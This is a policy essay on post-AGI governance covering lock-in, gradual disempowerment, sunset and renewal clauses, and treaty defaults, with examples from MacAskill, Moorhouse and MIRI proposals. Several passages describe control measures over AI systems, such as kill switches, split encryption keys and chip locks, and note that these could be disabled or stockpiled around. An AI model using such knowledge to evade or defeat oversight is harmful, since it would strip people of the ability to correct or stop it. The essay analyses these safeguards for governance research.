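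Even if no single power dominated, several powers could each lock in their own order if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill admits that defenders have never kept such an advantage for long. Castles and trenches protected them until attackers found ways around them. He also suggests that two powers could bind themselves by treaty, if each built its military machines to obey the treaty and could verify that the other had done the same. Neither could then withdraw on six months' notice, the way any party to the USMCA can.

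Rivalry makes it harder to prevent drift. A country that halts technology to protect its values will fall behind one that doesn't, so only a regime with no serious rivals could safely do it. But competition doesn't always keep a society open to change. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a model in which AI makes it easier for elites to shape public opinion. This can give competing elites a reason to unite the public behind them to shut out future competitors.

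A regime needn't meet all these conditions at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the forty after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

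Those figures depend entirely on each stage lasting twice as long as the one before, which no government has managed for long. Pisistratus entrenched himself in Athens, but his family lost power within about fifty years. MacAskill's argument holds only if AGI gives rulers something Pisistratus lacked, such as guards who can't change sides.

### Rulers who need nobody

People could lose their influence even if nobody set out to build a permanent regime. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and most obey the law voluntarily. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs loyal police, and individual officers can refuse an order.

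If AI did most jobs, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. If AI also did the policing, governments could watch for unrest and break it up early.

Advanced AI could remove the threat of revolt without making revolt impossible. In the simplified version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a poor household's future income was worth 100 without any concessions, and a successful revolution was worth 130. If the household would lose everything in a failed revolt, it should rebel only if the chance of success is above 77%. Police machines that cut that chance to 70% would therefore remove the threat, even though most attempts would still succeed.

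The nearest existing comparison is with states funded by oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states lose their incentive to look after their citizens, and that states funded by AI taxes would too. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments spend heavily on jobs and services for citizens. Oil seems to have reduced Saudis' political influence more than their income. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

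But even the Saudi monarchy still has to worry about its people. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the king announced about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing and jobs. A ruler with automated police might not have spent the money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it is hard for a regime to ensure that its human supporters stay loyal for ever, and that this would be much easier with AI supporters.

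*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, offers the more hopeful view that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections might continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to recommend and draft laws.

Human soldiers can refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If machines that obeyed the president replaced those soldiers, he would stay in power despite losing the election. Machines designed to follow the constitution would remove him, perhaps more dependably than soldiers would.

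*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) speculates that this could happen as public bodies lose the expertise to prevent problems. Once their expertise fell below some level, they could rebuild it only by competing for resources with AI systems that already did the work.

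### Turmoil before stability

AI could cause large shocks of its own. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that AGI might stabilise simple, well-defined areas of life while destabilising complex ones. Societies have put off conflicts, such as the one between economic growth and environmental limits, partly because people act slowly and have limited power. AGI would make these conflicts harder to postpone.

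Finnveden and colleagues expect turmoil too. If AGI made inventions and political struggles happen ten times faster, people would live through a decade of wars and coups in a year. They think this would give leaders a strong reason to seek stability, even if those leaders cared only about their own lifetimes. That is plausible, but leaders who want stability don't always get it, and the first attempts might fail. Once a regime is established, the researchers worry most about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage where power is centralised.

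So the shocks could get worse before they stopped, and whoever won might then be very hard to remove. A war in those years could shape the future more than earlier wars did, because the losers might never get another chance.

The researchers also give a reason to expect stability eventually, even if few people want it now. If society had a 1% chance each century of entering an order it could never leave, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. The chance per century might instead fall towards zero, but something would have to keep it there, and the researchers would count that as a kind of stability too.

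Stability need not cover everything. A government that could put down any revolution could still let citizens vote it out. The researchers think it might be good to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and leave the rest open to democratic change. But enforcing such a ban for ever might require building much of the surveillance that a dictator would want, and then stopping anyone from using it for other purposes.

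## Would expiry and revision clauses work where AI enforces the rules?

One precaution against rules that AI could enforce forever is to give them an end date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution carry a reauthorization clause, so that it would lapse after, say, twenty years unless people renewed it. He cites Jefferson's proposed 19-year limit and Intelsat's interim agreements as precedents.

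He thinks such clauses best suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle. His examples are what rights to give AI systems, how to use resources in space, and how to govern a national or multilateral project to build AGI. He offers the idea as one of many he hasn't examined deeply, and expects a good number of them to turn out misguided.

MacAskill gives the most detail on the AGI project, in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). His draft treaty borrows heavily from Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, which would let it decide most questions alone. But these terms would be interim, and members would have to replace them with definitive ones within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

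In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) want a time limit because the first project to build AGI might grow into a world government without anyone having planned one. They think people would design such a government better with more time to think and AGI to help. Both notes are unfinished, with no plans to continue them, and MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote his.

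If a deadline is tied to AGI, someone also has to declare that AGI has arrived. MacAskill's definition covers essentially all economically useful work, so the United States, which would lose most from new terms, could argue for years that people in some profession still outperformed AI. The 2045 date limits how long that argument could help it.

### A clock that counts computation

MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term in "subjective" time, so that the law expires after the world's computers have done a certain amount of work. This probably appeals because AI systems may come to do most research, trading and planning, and do it faster every year. Twenty calendar years could then bring more change than the whole twentieth century, and a law with a twenty-year term would be out of date long before its first renewal.

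Suppose a law lasts for 20 units of computation, where one unit is what the world's computers do in the law's first year. The law would last 20 years if their output stayed constant, but would expire during the fifth year if output doubled every year. At that rate, if each renewal also lasted 20 units, the second vote would come about a year after the first, and the third about seven months after that. Votes would soon be too frequent to be practical, so each term would need more units than the last, or a minimum length in years.

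People could also manipulate the clock. Opponents of a law could run pointless computations on their chips to bring the vote forward. Its supporters could switch chips off, hide them, or argue that some kinds of computer don't count. A regime that halted technological development to protect its values would also delay the votes on its own laws.

Operations are also an unstable unit, because each one achieves more over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one operation would achieve as much after five years as 243 did at the start.

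Someone would also have to track the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what that might involve, though their purpose is to halt dangerous AI development. Under their proposal, governments would have to find existing AI chips and move any cluster larger than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. That is a lot of inspection just to decide when a rule expires. A calendar date, with an earlier vote if computation passes some threshold, would give most of the benefit, and nobody could delay the vote past that date by tampering with the count.

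### Could machines make a lapse stick?

A mayor who wants slower traffic can lower the speed limit or build speed bumps. The next mayor can raise the limit again but would have to dig up the bumps. The legal scholar Oren Perez uses this comparison in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) to explain how software could hold governments to their promises. On the website stickK, people stake money on reaching a goal and forfeit it if they fail. Perez imagines a stricter version in which sensors check the result and nobody can cancel the contract.

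An expiry clause could work the same way. On the due date, an agency's payments and its access to databases would stop unless the legislature had sent a valid renewal. Police machines would not carry out orders that relied on a lapsed law. Oklahoma officials have kept the convention question off the ballot since 1970, but an automated election system could print it.

Automatic enforcement would deal with officials who ignore a deadline, but they caused few of the failures of expiry and revision clauses. In nearly all the American referendums since 1984 on calling a constitutional convention, more people voted no than yes. Congress votes to renew its temporary tax breaks. AI can end a law on time, but it can't make voters want a convention or make legislators read a review before they renew a law.

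Strict enforcement would also prevent officials from saving agencies or rules that are due to expire. When Texas legislators left the plumbing board without a law to continue it, the governor kept it running. British ministers dropped their plan to let EU rules expire en masse after officials kept finding rules that weren't on the list. An AI applying the original bill to the letter would have abolished the unlisted rules too.

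Perez argues that commitments written in code need a release mechanism, because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have less power over software than over officials. But anyone who can use this mechanism can also use it to avoid the expiry date.

### Who guards the clause?

An AI enforcer strong enough to shut down a government on its expiry date could also keep that government in power afterwards. Athenians voted Pisistratus a bodyguard for his protection, and he used it to seize the citadel. A president who can give the AI orders can tell it to ignore the date, but if nobody can give it orders, nobody can correct its mistakes.

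In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse notes that control of a force able to police great powers would be the biggest prize in politics. He thinks an AI-run force might be harder to capture than a human one, because rival powers could design it together and, in principle, make its motives tamper-proof and easy to check. That would take much better methods of alignment and inspection than anyone has now. He also admits that if each side built its own enforcer, neither could easily verify that the other's worked as described.

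MacAskill's draft treaty divides control instead. Half the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its AI models and give each founding country part of the key, and two thirds of the countries would have to agree to unlock a model. He concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches.

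Divided control can help or hinder an expiry clause, depending on the default. Suppose any action needs the agreement of six of the nine founders. If six must agree to switch the system off at the end of its term, any four can keep it running, but if it stops unless six agree to unlock it for another term, any four can end it.

Scher and colleagues mention hardware that would work in the second way. Manufacturers would build locks into new AI chips, and the chips would stop working unless several countries kept approving their use. The locks are meant to deter countries from leaving an agreement, since the others could then withhold approval. The same locks could enforce an expiry date, at least until somebody learned to disable them or built up a stock of older chips.

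### Votes that can go only one way

Even if AI enforced the rules perfectly, a renewal vote would be useful only if voters might say no. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill points out that people will probably choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and might one day choose those of their own children. A dictator who had designed citizens to support him wouldn't need to watch them. People might also alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a party, and social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists.

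Suppose ordinary voters renew 90% of good laws and 30% of bad ones. A yes vote is three times as likely for a good law as for a bad one, so it is decent evidence that the law is good. If someone has shaped the voters to renew 99% of good laws and 97% of bad ones, a yes vote is almost no evidence. Making laws lapse by default wouldn't help, because these voters would almost always renew even a bad one.

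Digital citizens might multiply very fast, so under one person, one vote, the country that made the most of them could take over a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's share of the vote. They point out that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to make the first arrangement temporary. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of their note, added that the fastest-growing faction within each country could still win control of that country's share.

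AI might also make voters better informed. MacAskill wants citizens to have superintelligent advisers that can show them how to protect their own power. These would help only if they were independent of the officials seeking renewal. In the dispute over Section 702, the American government asked Congress to renew a surveillance power while withholding a court ruling on how agencies had used it, and a government that supplied the advisers could withhold much more.

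The first renewal is the most likely to be a real choice. Twenty years into a new order, every human voter over twenty would have been born before it began and would have grown up at least partly under other influences. But a government could have created any number of AI voters by then, so the rules on who may vote would matter as much as the date of the renewal.

### If people stop dying

Jefferson proposed that a law expire once half the adults alive when it was made have died, which would now take about 29 years. If medicine ended ageing and hardly anyone died, the law might never expire.

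He also described the term as the time it takes for a new majority to replace the old one, which can still be calculated if nobody dies. Take a country with 5.7 million adults, where 99,000 people turn 21 each year and nobody dies. The newcomers would outnumber the original adults after about 58 years. By then there would be about 11.4 million adults, so the next new majority would take 115 years to form, and the one after that 230. If people had fewer children, it would take longer still. If someone could copy six million digital adults, a new majority might form in an afternoon. The term would depend on whoever controlled births and copying, so a fixed number of years would be safer.

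Regular votes would still give everyone a say in the rules, but young adults would join an electorate in which the number of older voters never fell, and each new age group would make up a smaller share of voters.

The same people could also stay in office indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An expiring constitution would be little use against such a ruler, because he would still be there to write the next one. A society without natural death would therefore need limits on how long anyone could hold power, and those limits would have to count a person and their copies as one person.

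### Can the clause itself expire?

If a reset clause can lapse like any other rule, the people who gain from the existing order will try to drop it at the first opportunity. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, removed all later deadlines when the first one arrived. If nobody can repeal the clause, the people who wrote it have locked in a rule that governs all later rules.

That is a milder lock-in than fixing the laws themselves, because later generations could still choose their contents. But a machine enforcing the clause would need definitions of a law, a voter and a valid vote that lasted as long as the clause did. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the coming settlement over AI, warns that language drafted under time pressure for treaties, company charters or AI models' instructions could permanently shape the future. MacAskill's older example of careless wording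 is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which keeps referring to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies hold vastly more resources than the Moon.

One compromise would let people repeal the clause, but only by two votes a full term apart. Sweden requires two votes to amend its constitution, with an election in between. With a twenty-year term, a group that wanted to make its own power permanent would have to win twice, twenty years apart. This would stop a majority that held power only briefly, but not a group that could shape the electorate between the two votes.

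### The case for permanence

Some rules work only if they never lapse. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI smarter than people at every mental task. It would ban large training runs and have no end date. The parties would lift the restrictions only when conditions were safe enough. They might, for example, first require years of success in solving alignment problems.

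The agreement would come up for review every three years, but amending it would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would include only the two leading powers. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters during that year. The other countries could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence.

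Suppose instead that this ban expired every twenty years, with a 5% chance each time that the parties failed to renew it. The chance of at least one lapse in five renewals would be about 23%. If a single lapse could lead to an irreversible disaster, that is a very high risk to take for the chance to reconsider.

Moorhouse adds that parties who expect a deal to end may start racing before it does, to be in a strong position when they renegotiate. If a banned system took three years to build, a government that expected a lapse in year 20 would start by year 17, and a rival that foresaw this would start earlier. Ending the ban on a condition rather than a date avoids this countdown. But either leading power could then keep the ban in place after the danger had passed, if the ban suited it.

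Temporary promises are also worth less to anyone who gives something up for them. *Law-Following AI 3* describes countries agreeing not to build military AI in return for security guarantees from those that do. If the guarantee ran out after twenty years, a country that had kept the agreement might have neither military AI nor a protector. MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal has the same problem. They want the AGI project's government to be temporary, but they also want countries outside the project to have credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty later, and those assurances would have to outlast the government that gave them.

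Moorhouse mainly argues that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. He supposes that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming lead in AI, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with one. He also supposes that each country cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each country would then value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

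The gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. At even odds, the two countries need only 200 units between them to be as well off as if they gambled, which leaves 98% of the resources to share. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the gain falls to 60%, and at 99% it is about 9%. Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

An expiry date gives up part of this insurance, because a side that has pulled ahead by then will demand better terms. Moorhouse still sees some use for an expiry date. A first deal could cover only the resources that countries could use within twenty years, and commit the countries to negotiate over the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and he thinks this arguably made the treaty possible, since its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth.

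Moorhouse's figures depend on leaders caring about proportional gains, and a leader who wanted everything might prefer the gamble. The deal would also have to hold once one side became strong enough to break it. He is fairly unsure that any enforcement would work then, though he is more hopeful than not.

Permanent bargains made early would also bind people who didn't understand what they were trading. Moorhouse notes that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, and that most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. He suggests capping what anyone can stake, perhaps at 10% of their future claims, to limit such mistakes. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model judged that it had been unwise from the start.

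Replying to Moorhouse's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties could go further by agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people, or machines, to work out the terms later. That would keep the insurance if the later judges were fair, but the losing side would have to hope that the winner didn't control those judges.

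### Different defaults for powers and protections

The arguments for expiry and for permanence could both be right about different rules. Grants of power could lapse unless people renewed them, while protections continued unless people repealed them. The defaults would differ because a government can ask again for an inspector's powers if they lapse by accident, but a minority that loses its rights that way may not have the votes to get them back. India's Anglo-Indians lost their nominated seats when Parliament left them out of an extension.

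This matters for AI rights, one of MacAskill's examples. If AI systems had legal protection for twenty years but no vote, they would depend entirely on others to renew it. If the protection instead stayed in force during a scheduled review, people could still correct it. An expiry date would make more sense for a right to vote, because voting is also a form of power. If AI systems could copy themselves, a permanent right to vote might give them control of the government.

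Many rules both protect people and give someone power. A ban on superintelligence would protect everyone, but it would also let inspectors into the world's data centres. Governments could make the ban permanent and the inspectors' powers temporary, but the ban might not last long once those powers expired and nobody could check it. People would also have a reason to describe their powers as protections, as Babylonian lenders described their loans as investments.

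A time limit can also apply to the removal of protections. In 2025 the US House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years after enactment, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper opposing such a ban, objects that it would replace state and local laws "with nothing". Two senators agreed to shorten the term to five years, according to eWeek's *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws For Five Years*. The Senate then dropped the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

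Supporters often compared the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access. Center for American Progress (2025) replied that the tax law was much narrower and had a sunset provision. But Congress passed that law for three years in 1998, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. States that accepted the AI ban might also have waited far longer than planned to regain their powers.

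The idea returned in 2026 with a shorter term. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to TechYes' *A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws for three years* (2026). TensorFeed reports that the override would cover laws on how companies develop AI models. If Congress did not act, the states would regain their powers after three years, so companies that preferred a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

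States have written such clauses too. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025, but that spring the legislature extended it to July 2027. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models has no end date, but it requires a state department to advise every year, starting by 2027, on whether its definitions need updating. This review covers only the definitions, which probably go out of date fastest, and leaves the law's duties in force.

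### A treaty on space resources

MacAskill thinks space deserves early attention because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country that captured much of that energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them.

Imagine that in 2030 two large powers, A and B, and a group of smaller countries agree to divide the solar system's resources 40:40:20 for twenty years. By 2050, A has by far the best rockets and machines. Peaceful use of all the resources would be worth 100. The table shows what each party gets if they fail to agree on new terms, and what each might get from a new deal that splits the gains from agreeing equally. All the numbers are invented.

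| Default in 2050 | Without a new deal (A / B / others) | With a new deal (A / B / others) |
|---|---|---|
| The old shares continue | 40 / 40 / 20 | No deal that all would accept |
| No rule | 70 / 15 / 6, with 9 lost in conflict | 73 / 18 / 9 |
| Freeze, with existing sites only | 10 / 10 / 5 | 35 / 35 / 30 |

If the old shares continue, the others can refuse when A asks for more, and nothing changes. That is good for B and the smaller countries. But if AI enforced the treaty, the shares that a few negotiators chose in 2030 could last forever, along with any mistakes they made.

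If the treaty expires and no rule replaces it, A can threaten a scramble and take nearly three quarters of everything. All sides would probably spend the 2040s preparing for that scramble rather than using the resources well. If A then gained a permanent lead, there might never be another negotiation.

Under a freeze, everyone keeps their existing sites but can't open new ones. Deadlock now hurts A as well, so its lead in rockets gives it no advantage in the negotiations. The smaller countries benefit most from this default because they lose least from a deadlock. They could abuse this by holding out for more, so the treaty might let a large majority of countries end the freeze after a few years.

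MacAskill suggests something like a freeze for resources beyond the solar system. Countries would need international agreement to claim them, or perhaps could travel there only for science. A 1991 protocol similarly bans mining in Antarctica. From 2048 countries can call a conference to review the ban, but it stays until they have a binding agreement on how to regulate mining. The ban was probably easier to agree on because hardly anyone was ready to mine Antarctica in 1991, and countries might likewise find it easier to agree on a freeze in space before mining there is profitable.

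A freeze is also the hardest default to enforce. In the example, A would gain 30 by seizing what it could if the default were the old shares, but 60 if it were a freeze. An enforcer strong enough to protect the old shares might therefore be too weak to maintain a freeze. If the parties can build an enforcer that A couldn't defeat or capture by 2050, a freeze is the best of the three defaults, because it keeps the choice open without rewarding the strongest party. If they can't, A can take its 70 despite the treaty.
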